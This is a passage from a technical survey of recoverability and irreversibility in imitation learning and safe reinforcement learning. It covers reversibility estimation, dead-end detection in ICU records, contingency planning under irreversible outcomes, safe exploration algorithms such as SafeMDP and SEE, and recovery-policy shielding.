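where $\pi^{E}(s)$ is the expert's action in state $s$, and $Q^{E}_t(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the learner takes action $a$ at step $t$ and the expert acts from then until the end. So $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. "Recoverable" here refers to reward, and it is the expert who does the recovering.

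Suppose the warehouse job lasts 1,000 steps and the expert goes to Dock and stays there. With Pit fenced off, the worst single mistake is to step from Dock into Aisle, which loses 0.5 on the way out and 0.5 on the way back, so $\mu = 1$. With Pit open, driving over the ledge at the first step loses 499.5, so $\mu = 499.5$. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives DAgger's bound as $\mu T\varepsilon$, so the fence reduces the bound by a factor of about 500. If $\mu$ grows in proportion to $T$, DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

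*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) adapts the recoverability condition for use when the true reward is unknown, by taking the maximum over a set of possible value functions. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the condition to several agents. A small bound then rules out cases where one agent's deviation causes a "car crash" that even the expert couldn't recover from in the rest of the episode.

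It would be natural to conclude that cloning is suitable only where mistakes are cheap. Foster and colleagues show that this is too pessimistic if the expert is deterministic and the set of policies $\Pi$ that the learner chooses from contains the expert's. Cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models, then has a regret of at most the order of

$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

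after $n$ demonstrations, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The parameter $\mu$ doesn't appear. The proof bounds the probability that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, and a departure can't cost more than $R$, however bad it is. Permanent mistakes remain permanent, but enough demonstrations make them rare.

They also prove that asking the expert can't improve on this in general. For some problems with $\mu = 1$, every method, interactive or not, has a regret of at least the order of $T/n$. Interaction does help if the learner uses a separate policy for each time step, with nothing shared between them, but hardly anyone builds learners that way. If the expert acts partly at random, recovery matters again, because cloning may need a number of demonstrations proportional to $T^2$, and a condition similar to a small $\mu$ reduces this to the order of $T$.

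The comparison also depends on the unit used to count the expert's help. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts single labelled states and lets the learner ask about one state per attempt. If an answer counts as much as $C$ recorded states from a demonstration, the guarantee for asking is better than the one for cloning when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. In the fenced warehouse, $R$ is 500 and $\mu$ is 1, so asking has the better guarantee even if an answer counts as much as a hundred recorded states. With Pit open, $R/\mu$ is about 1 and the advantage disappears. On several simulated robot control tasks, Li and Zhang's method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

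Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find a different benefit of asking the expert, for learners too simple to represent the expert's policy. Such a learner can come close to the expert's performance by asking, if it can represent how much reward the expert would earn after each action. They prove that recorded demonstrations alone don't suffice for this in general. In their experiments, the advantage of asking was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

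A learner can't calculate $\mu$ from demonstrations, because it would need to know how the expert would fare in states that the expert never visited. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) instead estimates whether the learner's current policy will return to the expert's path. The method simulates the next steps with a learned model and scores how closely they resemble the expert's behaviour. In a maze task, these scores predicted actual recovery within 15 steps more accurately when the simulation covered more steps.

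## Estimating from experience which actions can be undone

An agent without a map can still keep a record of where it has been. If the warehouse robot has gone from Dock to Aisle and back many times, the record shows that it can undo that step. If it has never come back from Annex, the record doesn't show whether there is no way back or the robot never looked for one. Every method that learns reversibility from experience has to deal with this ambiguity.

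### Which observation came first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action $a$ in a state $s$ as the highest probability of getting back to $s$ that any policy can achieve:

$$\phi_K(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\, \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}\left[\text{the agent is back in } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps} \mid \text{it takes } a \text{ in } s\right].$$

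Without the limit $K$, they call an action reversible if this probability is 1 and irreversible if it is 0.

Computing whether an action can be undone would mean searching for the best way back from every state. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes training a neural network on an easier task, which is to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. A predictable order suggests an irreversible change. For example, when a glass falls off a table and shatters, it is always on the table first and on the floor afterwards. A rubber ball bounces back up, so it can be on the floor before or after it is at table height.

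For training, the software takes two observations at most $w$ steps apart from a recorded run and shuffles them. The network encodes each observation as a vector, combines the two vectors and outputs the probability that the first observation shown came earlier. The timestamps provide the right answer, so the method needs neither rewards nor human labels of which actions are reversible. The window $w$ excludes distant pairs because their order is usually either trivial or impossible to guess. The method treats an action as irreversible if the network is confident enough that the state before the action always precedes the state after it.

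A theorem links this order to reversibility. Let $\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that $s$ comes later than the state that $a$ led to, if both occur in a run of an agent with policy $\pi$ and the software picks one visit to each at random. Let $\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that this agent returns to $s$ after taking $a$. Then

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi_\pi(s,a).$$

The factor of one half comes from agents that go back and forth forever. They are certain to return, but $s$ is the later state in only half of the pairs. The bound means that the return probability is at most twice the score, so at a score of 0.01 the agent returns at most 2% of the time. When the score is 0.5 or more, the bound allows any return probability, so a high score does not prove that the agent can undo the action.

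This result concerns a single policy, and another policy might find a way back. If the agent picks every action with probability at least $\rho$, it follows the best way back by chance with probability at least $\rho^K$, and Grinsztajn and colleagues show that $\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \geq \rho^K \phi_K(s,a)/2$. This bound shrinks quickly as $K$ grows. In one position they show from the puzzle game Sokoban, undoing a single push takes at least 17 moves. With four equally likely moves per step, the bound is about 3 in 100 billion, which is too small for any network to measure. When the way back is long, the method therefore depends on the network generalising from similar situations, which the theorem does not guarantee.

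### A penalty and a filter

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate in two ways. During exploration, they penalize the agent for each transition that seems hard to reverse, though it will still take an irreversible step if the reward outweighs the penalty. They also filter the policy's actions before the agent takes them. A second network predicts the reversibility score from the current observation and the proposed action, and if the score is below a threshold, the agent draws another action.

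They tested both in 2021 on small games. In one, an agent has to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid. Stepping on grass turns it brown permanently but does not reduce the reward. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, walked across the grass, while one also trained with the penalty learned to keep to a stone path. An agent with the filter, which had been trained beforehand on random walks, learned more slowly but never stepped on the grass during training. With the threshold below 0.2, the agent spoiled some grass, and above 0.4 it never reached the goal.

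In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. An agent whose only reward was the penalty reached the maximum of 200 steps. Ferret reports that in a version with a limit of 50,000 steps, a policy that chose at random among the actions that passed the filter kept the pole up until the limit, whereas two standard learning algorithms lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The filter had learned from random runs that lasted 20 steps on average. CartPole suits the method unusually well, because keeping the pole up is almost the same task as staying able to return it to upright.

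In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. An agent with the penalty consistently solved all 1,000 test levels and did better than the same agent without it. According to Ferret, only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but about half of the levels require at least one. The penalty evidently still allowed these actions, while a strict filter would have made those levels unsolvable.

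Randomness in the environment makes the threshold harder to choose. On a grid beside a cliff, a random walker with a filter threshold of 0.1 survived all 250 steps without wind, but only 12.5 on average when wind pushed it towards the cliff 40% of the time. With the threshold raised to 0.4, it again survived all 250 steps.

Neither the penalty nor the filter distinguishes good irreversible changes from bad ones. In the warehouse, Aisle always comes before Annex and before Pit, so Annex and Pit get the same score and the filter blocks both.

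### Counting returns and undoing steps

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that the order network's estimates can reflect an agent's habits rather than how the environment works, and that the network gives the agent no way to recover from a bad move. They replace it with a running score for each action, which moves slightly towards 1 if the agent returns within $K$ steps to the state it was in before the action, and slightly towards 0 otherwise. The agent loses some reward for taking actions with low scores. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the software returns the agent to the previous state.

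In their experiments, "much worse" means that the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at most three times the current estimate. All estimates start at $-1$, so the limit starts at $-3$. Leaving the small penalty aside, an ordinary step has a reward of $-1$ and gives $-1 - 0.99 = -1.99$, which is above the limit, so the software doesn't undo it. A step over a cliff has a reward of $-100$, so the software undoes it. If the estimates started at 0, the limit would also be 0, and the software would undo every ordinary step.

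On a cliff-walking task, the method reduced falls from 2.2 per episode with ordinary Q-learning to 0.004. On a taxi task, it reduced illegal pick-ups and drop-offs from 110 per episode to 0.07. But the taxi agent did not learn to avoid illegal actions. The software undid 111.5 steps per episode, close to the number of illegal actions the ordinary agent took, so the agent apparently kept attempting illegal actions and the software erased them along with their penalties. The average rewards on both tasks are consistent with this, since they match what the agent would earn if undone steps carried no penalty.

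Using only the undo worked slightly better than the full method. Using only the penalty for low scores led to 2.4 falls per episode, worse than ordinary Q-learning. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to loops and resets in the two tasks, which distort the tally. Another likely reason is that the tally records whether the agent went back, not whether it could have. An agent on its way to the goal has no reason to go back, so its best moves get low scores.

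The undo works only if the environment can restore the previous state, for example from a saved copy. A simulator can do this easily, but Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult in real systems. The harm must also show immediately, because the software goes back only one step and can't reverse a mistake discovered twenty steps later.

### Dead ends

In medicine, the consequences of a mistake may appear hours or days later. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead end as a state from which every course of action leads to a bad outcome, even if that outcome is still many steps away. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) searches for such states in the intensive care records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died.

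They trained a network on a reward of $-1$ for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The optimal value $Q_D(s,a)$ is then minus the probability of death if the patient receives treatment $a$ now and the best possible care afterwards. Their safety rule limits how often a policy may choose a treatment:

$$\pi(s,a) \leq 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This measure is based on outcomes instead of returns, so in the warehouse it could flag Pit without flagging Annex. A second network, trained with a reward of 1 for recovery, confirms each flag.

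The method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Fatemi and colleagues did not test it on records from another hospital, and they warn doctors not to take a flag as proof that a patient is beyond help.

An average can hide a small chance of a very bad outcome. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) therefore estimates the whole distribution of outcomes and judges each treatment by the average of its worst cases. Its warnings came 10 hours earlier on average than those of previous methods, and detection rose by 20%.

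### Why an average prediction hides a fall

Averages cause a more basic problem for agents that plan from camera images. Many use a latent world model, a network that condenses each image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and predicts how an action will change it. The planner tries action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to that of a goal image.

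Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, show how this fails on thin ice. Suppose an agent ends up at position 10 if the ice holds and gets stuck at position 5 if it breaks, with equal probability. Developers usually train the model to minimise squared error. For a prediction $m$, the expected error is

$$0.5\,(m-10)^2 + 0.5\,(m-5)^2,$$

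which is smallest at $m = 7.5$. No agent ever ends up there, and to the planner it looks like a point on the way to the goal. The fall has disappeared from the prediction.

In their worked example, each step is a block of five actions. The direct path crosses ice and takes 10 steps if the ice holds, but with probability 0.5 the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30$ steps on average. A detour round the ice takes 20 steps, so it is the better choice.

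A planner that uses only the average prediction can't choose correctly in every environment. In a second environment, the crossing always leads to the in-between point and reaches the goal in 10 steps. The average prediction is the same in both environments, so the planner makes the same choice in both, and as with the two doors, a longer search does not help. If it crosses, it loses 10 steps on average on the thin ice, and if it takes the detour, it loses 10 steps in the safe environment.

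Chowdhury and colleagues call their alternative Contingent Latent Planning. It draws eight possible futures for each plan and scores the plan by the average time to the goal, counting a fall as if it took the whole episode. The planner still takes a risk if doing so lowers the average time. If the ice broke less than 25% of the time, crossing would take under 20 steps on average and would be the right choice. The penalty for a fall grows with the length of the episode. With 1,000 steps instead of 50, crossing would make sense only if the risk of a fall were below about 1%. The score leaves out damage that outlasts the episode, such as a broken robot.

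### A distance that depends on direction

Drawing futures that include a fall helps only if the score treats the fall as bad. Let $z$ be the agent on the ice, $z'$ the agent after falling through, and $g$ the goal. Falling takes one step, so the distance $d(z,z')$ is at most 1. If the distance is symmetric, $d(z',z)$ is at most 1 as well. The route from $z'$ to the goal can't be longer than the route via $z$, so

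$$d(z',g) \leq d(z',z) + d(z,g) \leq 1 + d(z,g).$$

With a symmetric distance, a fall adds at most one step to the agent's distance from the goal, even though the agent can no longer reach the goal. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) also finds symmetric distances poorly suited to irreversible environments.

Chowdhury and colleagues use a quasimetric, a distance that can differ by direction. Training increases the distance between random pairs of images but keeps consecutive images at most one step apart. A recorded fall consists of consecutive images, so the distance from before the fall to after it stays short. No recorded episode shows a recovery, so the distance back grows to a cap of 50 steps. The network thus learns which outcomes are irreversible without needing labels.

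In theory, this distance is the smallest number of steps between two states in the recordings, so it is too short when outcomes are random. A slippery ramp that takes ten attempts on average counts as one step, and a single lucky escape can make a fall look reversible. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) reports that earlier quasimetric methods fail in random environments, and proposes a training method meant to work there too. Asymmetry also varies by task. When *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) split a learned distance into a symmetric and a directional part, the directional part dominated in a block-pushing task, but not in every task.

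### Nine tasks with ice, pits and locked doors

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their planner on nine simulated tasks. In seven of them, a typical attempt to cross the hazard fails half the time, and failure makes the goal unreachable. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 attempts per task. "One future" uses the new distance with a single average prediction. "Learned policy" is the method with the best average among three that learn to act directly from the recordings.

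| Task | Published planner | One future | Learned policy | Contingent Latent Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patch | 75.0 | 77.5 | 67.0 | 99.5 |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0 | 57.5 | 73.5 | 83.5 |
| Random pushes, nothing irreversible | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One of two doors locked | 0.0 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 71.0 |
| Robot arm, narrow danger zone | 60.5 | 67.5 | 78.0 | 92.0 |
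| Robot arm, wide danger zone | 57.0 | 69.0 | 79.5 | 90.5 |
| Pushed block can fall into a pit | 37.5 | 14.5 | 31.0 | 13.5 |
| Pusher can fall into a pit | 46.0 | 36.0 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Carried cube can fall into a hole | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 45.4 | 53.6 | 56.9 | 66.8 |

The planner does badly on the last three tasks for reasons that have little to do with irreversibility. The cube barely affects the embedding, because the arm fills most of the image. The safe route around the pit first leads away from the goal, and the planner looks only five steps ahead.

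To find out which parts of the planner matter, Chowdhury and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the planner on four tasks that would be easy without the hazard. The full planner succeeded in 91.4% of attempts. It succeeded in 70.1% when it used one average prediction instead of eight futures, and in 63.4% when it used the ordinary embedding distance instead of the new one. A symmetric version of the new distance did no better than the embedding distance. Giving the single-prediction planner about twenty times as much search helped only on the ice patch.

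The third part, branching, lets a plan depend on what the agent will observe along the way. Suppose two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps, but one is locked, and a wrong guess adds 8 steps. Guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, so the agent can reach the goal in 12 by checking it first. A planner with a fixed sequence of actions can't benefit from the switch. On the four hazard tasks, branching added only 2.5 points, because falls come without warning and no observation could have changed the plan.

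The lead over the version without branching is probably smaller than the 6.8 points reported in the main comparison over all nine tasks. On the four hazard tasks, that comparison's scores for the version without branching are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for 32 futures, which are lower than the scores for eight. With the eight-future scores, the lead is about 3 points.

### Checking the estimates

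A return that never appears in the data may still be possible. If a robot's shift always ends in Aisle, the step from Dock to Aisle looks as irreversible as the drop into Pit. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by learning from agents whose behaviour keeps changing and stays partly random. A developer can also check an action flagged as irreversible by repeating the estimate with runs from a different policy. If the flag only reflects the first policy's habits, it should weaken. For important actions, it is better to train a policy in a simulator solely to get back. A single success shows that return is possible, but failures are evidence against it only if the policy was trained thoroughly for that goal.

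If the window is too short, a slow return can look like no return. If each attempt at the ramp succeeds one time in ten, the robot gets back within five attempts 41% of the time and within fifty attempts 99.5% of the time. The developer can check for this by repeating the estimate with longer and longer windows and seeing which flags disappear. Task performance is a poor guide to the right window. In the taxi task of Sorstkins and colleagues, performance was best with a window of zero steps and fell as the window grew. The developer should instead set the window to the longest time a return can take and still be useful.

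The estimate may miss a rare fall entirely. If a crossing fails 1% of the time, eight sampled futures will all show a safe crossing 92% of the time, even if the model is perfect. Developers can test the model on recordings it was not trained on. Chowdhury and colleagues took moments when an agent was close to a hazard and compared the share of sampled futures that showed a fall with how often the agent really fell. The two matched well, although falls followed only 1.2% to 5.5% of these moments. To get this match, they had to fill up to half of the training data with such moments, which they found by reading positions from the simulator. A developer who has only camera recordings would need another way to know where the hazards are.

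If the recordings contain no falls, the model has no examples of falls to learn from, and sampling more futures from it does not help. The number of safe crossings then limits what a developer can conclude about the risk. If the risk of a fall were 1% per crossing, 300 safe crossings in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. Ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 safe crossings in a row.

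## Exploring while keeping a way back

An agent that learns in the real world can rarely make thousands of trial crossings before deciding whether a crossing is safe. People learning a risky skill often stay where they can still stop. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot of a model helicopter who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time flies so low that it would land safely if switched off. They turned this habit into a condition that a planning algorithm can enforce, allowing the agent to explore only while it can probably still return to where it started.

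### The chance of getting home

The agent starts in a home state $s_0$. It doesn't know the true environment, but it has a belief $\beta$, which assigns a probability to each possible set of transition probabilities $P$. It follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time $T$, for example because fuel is running low, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

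$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\left[\Pr\nolimits_P\left(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \mid \pi_o \text{ until } T, \text{ then } \pi_r\right)\right] \geq \delta.$$

At each step the agent is recalled with probability $1-\gamma$, so for $\gamma = 0.99$ the recall comes after about 100 steps on average. With $\delta = 0.98$, a recalled agent gets home at least 98% of the time, provided its beliefs are right. Here "recoverable" means that the agent can return to its home state by its own actions, regardless of reward. If the agent is certain that the MDP is communicating, every policy is $\delta$-safe for every $\delta$. Requiring $\delta = 1$ is too strict for most physical systems, because there is always some tiny chance of a breakdown.

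### Three simpler definitions that fail

A list of safe states and actions would be easier to give the agent, but it isn't enough because risk also depends on how often the agent uses them. If a bridge gives way in 1% of crossings, a robot that has to get home with probability at least 0.8 can cross it at most 22 times. Moldovan and Abbeel construct an MDP in which two policies take the same action in the same state, but one is safe at level 0.8 while the other is certain to end in a state it can't leave. They conclude that safety is a property of policies.

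The definition of $\delta$-safety requires a single return policy for all the environments the agent considers possible. Requiring only that each environment has some way home would be weaker, because the agent may not know which way to take. For example, a robot might go through a one-way door and face two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit. If it considers both arrangements equally likely, it gets home only half the time, even though a way home exists in both.

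Planning with the average of the possible environments fails too. Suppose a door is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently locked. In the average model, each attempt to open it succeeds with probability 0.5, so a robot that tries ten times gets through 99.9% of the time. In reality, if the first attempt fails, all the others will too, so the robot's chance of getting through is 50%.

### A stricter condition that a computer can check

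Checking $\delta$-safety exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for all large problems. The proof translates 3SAT, a classic logic puzzle, into a map. The puzzle is to assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause in a list has at least one true alternative out of three. On the map, each clause becomes a row of three gates, and a gate opens only if its alternative is true. One variable may control gates in several rows.

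The agent considers all combinations of values equally likely. Its plan is to leave home, go to the far side of the gates and wait there. It can return only by passing through an open gate in every row, so it has some chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast test for whether this simple plan meets a low enough safety level would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

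Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact condition with a stricter one. They do use the average model, with transition probabilities $p$, but charge the agent for uncertainty:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\left[\min\left(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\right)\right].$$

This correction is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities, even when the outcome itself is random. For a move that works either always or never, and that the agent believes to work with probability $q$, it is $-2q(1-q)$. That is $-0.5$ at even odds and about $-0.02$ if the agent is 99% sure. The two authors prove that with this correction, the average model never overestimates the chance of getting home. The calculation then has two steps:

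1. Find the best return policy in the average model, with a reward of 1 for reaching home and the correction $\sigma$ for each action on the way. Its value $v(s)$ is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from $s$.
2. Find the exploration policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left((1-\gamma)\, v(S_t) + \gamma\, \sigma(S_t, A_t)\right)\right] \geq \delta.$$

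Since the recall comes at step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, the first term averages the return probability over the possible recall times. The second term penalizes uncertain moves on the way out. Standard linear programming solves both steps. The agent then takes one action, updates its belief with what it sees and plans again.

One small test map shows how cautious the substitute, a lower bound on the chance of return, can be. The only way back crosses an unseen square with five equally likely heights, one of which blocks the agent, so the true chance of return is 0.8. In the average model, the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, which takes 1.25 attempts on average. Each attempt adds a penalty of $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, so the expected total is 0.4. The lower bound is therefore $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and the method assumes a 0.4 risk of failure, twice the true risk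 of 0.2.

In another respect the method is less strict than it looks, because its guarantee covers each plan separately. Each time the agent replans, its current position becomes the new home. If fifty plans in a row each carried an independent 2% risk, the agent would have only a 36% chance of getting through them all.

### Grid worlds and Martian terrain

The first experiments used grids in which each square has a random height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of adjacent squares. An explorer based on R-MAX, which goes wherever it can uncover the most, soon dropped into places it couldn't leave. With the safety constraint, it uncovered a larger share of randomly generated maps. In one case, the safe explorer avoided a move at first because it had not found a way back, then made the move after seeing more of the map.

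The second experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from a satellite. The rover moved between squares of 20 by 20 metres and could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much uncertainty about the terrain (its entropy) the rover removed within 15,000 steps:

| Safety level $\delta$ | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
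|---|---|---|
| 0 (no constraint) | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 0.98 level only in the uncorrected average model did no better. At level 1, safe exploration was impossible. Constrained rovers that accepted more risk learned more, and the rover at level 0.70 removed almost five times as much uncertainty as the one at 0.98.

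This approach requires a realistic probability for every possible environment, which designers seldom have. Later methods start from other kinds of knowledge.

### Growing a safe set from a known start

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Every state $s$ has a safety value, which must stay above a threshold $h$, and the agent gets noisy measurements of it as it moves around. The agent also knows that this value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (the Lipschitz constant). From a state $s'$ in its safe set, where the value is very probably at least $l(s')$, it can then certify another state $s$ without visiting it if

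$$l(s') - L\, d(s,s') \geq h,$$

where $d$ is the distance. With a threshold of 0, a lower limit of 5 and $L = 2$ per metre, everything within 2.5 metres is safe.

A certified state joins the safe set only if the agent can reach it from the set and get back through certified states. SafeMDP, the algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, sends the agent to states where a favorable measurement could enlarge the set, starting with the most uncertain one. It needs an initial safe set, which can be a single safe state in which the agent can stay. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after finitely many measurements.

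SafeMDP was tested on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. The rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe move. Without the requirement of a way back, the rover soon had no safe path to its next target. When the safety threshold was removed instead, it drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. The tests used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. As in the earlier Mars experiment, these are meant to keep each step safe, not the whole run.

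SafeMDP estimates safety values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same short time to update however many measurements there are. Like SafeMDP, the method requires knowing a safe start, the transitions and $L$, and it has a similar proven guarantee. On artificial grids and Martian terrain, it found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian process method, with no violations.

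These algorithms assume that each action has one known result. If results are random, the agent needs to know at least which ones are possible, according to *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023). An agent that doesn't know a dangerous result is possible can cause it by accident, while one that wrongly believes a danger is possible may avoid the best action forever, so that its regret grows in proportion to time. The agent must also know one safe subgraph, a set of states and actions that it can follow through a whole episode without a violation, because otherwise it could violate a constraint in its first episode. With this knowledge, the paper's algorithm works backwards from the last step and permits only actions whose possible results all leave a safe next action. Its regret grows with the square root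 of the number of episodes. The agent doesn't need a way back to its starting state because each episode begins there again.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends safe sets to random transitions in discrete and continuous spaces, and to unknown objects. The continuous and object versions lack the condition that the agent can return safely, and the paper leaves restoring it to future work, so a designer shouldn't count on a way back in those versions.

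### Feasible zones

A designer may know which states are forbidden but not exactly where each action leads. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) address this case in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Their agent keeps a set of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone consists of permitted states, each paired with actions whose possible next states are all in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone can therefore keep acting indefinitely without entering a forbidden state.

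Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), computes the largest feasible zone, tries everything in it, and uses the results to shrink the sets of possible next states outside it. This relies on the assumption that similar actions in similar states have similar results, again up to a constant $L$. The smaller sets allow a larger zone, and the cycle repeats until neither changes. Yang and colleagues call this end point an equilibrium and prove that, with finitely many states and actions, SEE reaches it in a finite number of rounds. They also prove that the zone can't grow without some assumption of this kind, because all the data come from inside it. Using every implication of the data would be NP-hard, so they use a faster approximation.

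SEE caused no violations in tests. On a simple system with a position and a velocity, it found the whole zone that would be safe under the true dynamics in 8 rounds. On a pendulum, it found 52% of the corresponding zone in 14 rounds.

A robot can stay in a feasible zone and still be unable to return to where it was. If Pit is the only forbidden place in the warehouse, the one-way door to Annex is part of the feasible zone, because the robot can stay in Annex safely forever. SafeMDP would keep the robot out of Annex. SEE can allow the move because Yang and colleagues assume that the experimenter can start the environment in any state. Otherwise, the robot would keep learning about Annex but never return to Dock.

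If the designer knows the transition probabilities as well as the forbidden states, the agent doesn't have to explore to find out what is safe. In *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 in every permitted state and 0 in every forbidden one, and make forbidden states impossible to leave. The optimal gain of a state is then the highest probability, under any policy, of starting there and never entering a forbidden state.

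### Handing over to a recovery policy

For a robot that sees the world through a camera, nobody can write down the transitions or a useful measure of distance between states. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains two policies for such robots. The task policy tries only to do the job. Each time it proposes an action, a network called a safety critic estimates how likely a constraint violation is after that action. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead and steers the robot towards a nearby state with less risk, which doesn't have to be where it started.

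The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations, which people can produce under supervision, for example by driving the robot at the nearest obstacle. For a task that involved pulling a block out from among others without toppling them, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough, but fewer gave much worse results. When the recovery policy takes over, the software attributes the outcome to the action the task policy proposed. Without this relabelling, the task policy didn't learn what its proposals led to, and the robot rarely completed the task.

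The method of Thananjeyan and colleagues had a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method on six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles. Violations still happened, and the method has no formal guarantee. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when they happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed. When the critic detects danger, the robot could call a human instead of relying on the recovery policy.

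Recovery policies are hard to train because they have to work close to failure. *SEVI* (2026) advises against training them by trial and error on a physical robot, which can damage it, and uses recorded corrections instead. It also hands over control when the critic has too little data about an action. *SafeExplorer* (2026) starts each training episode with the robot in a random pose, but the resulting policy was unreliable for Ant, one of the walking robots. Tests from such poses can also be too easy, because the designers didn't include face-down poses, which a robot that is still learning may end up in.

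Guaranteeing safety requires a better-understood backup policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) assume a simple controller and a safe region that the system provably never leaves under that controller. A state counts as recoverable if, after one more action by the learner, the controller can return the system to this region within a set number of steps and without a violation. If the probability of recovery is too low, the controller takes over immediately. The risks accepted at each step add up, so limiting the total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step. They report no violations in a set of simulated control tasks. *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup policy together with the task policy, but its safety proof holds only if the agent can correctly check whether the backup would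 keep it safe.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Many robots already have a policy that works safely but not very well, trained in a simulator or on old recordings. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use it as the fallback in a method called SOOPER. Each episode has a cost budget $d$, for instance for collisions. At step $t$, the agent takes its proposed action $a_t$ only if

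$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and following the cautious policy from then on. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3, leaving discounting aside. If the estimate is 5, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain, so the agent gains freedom as it learns.

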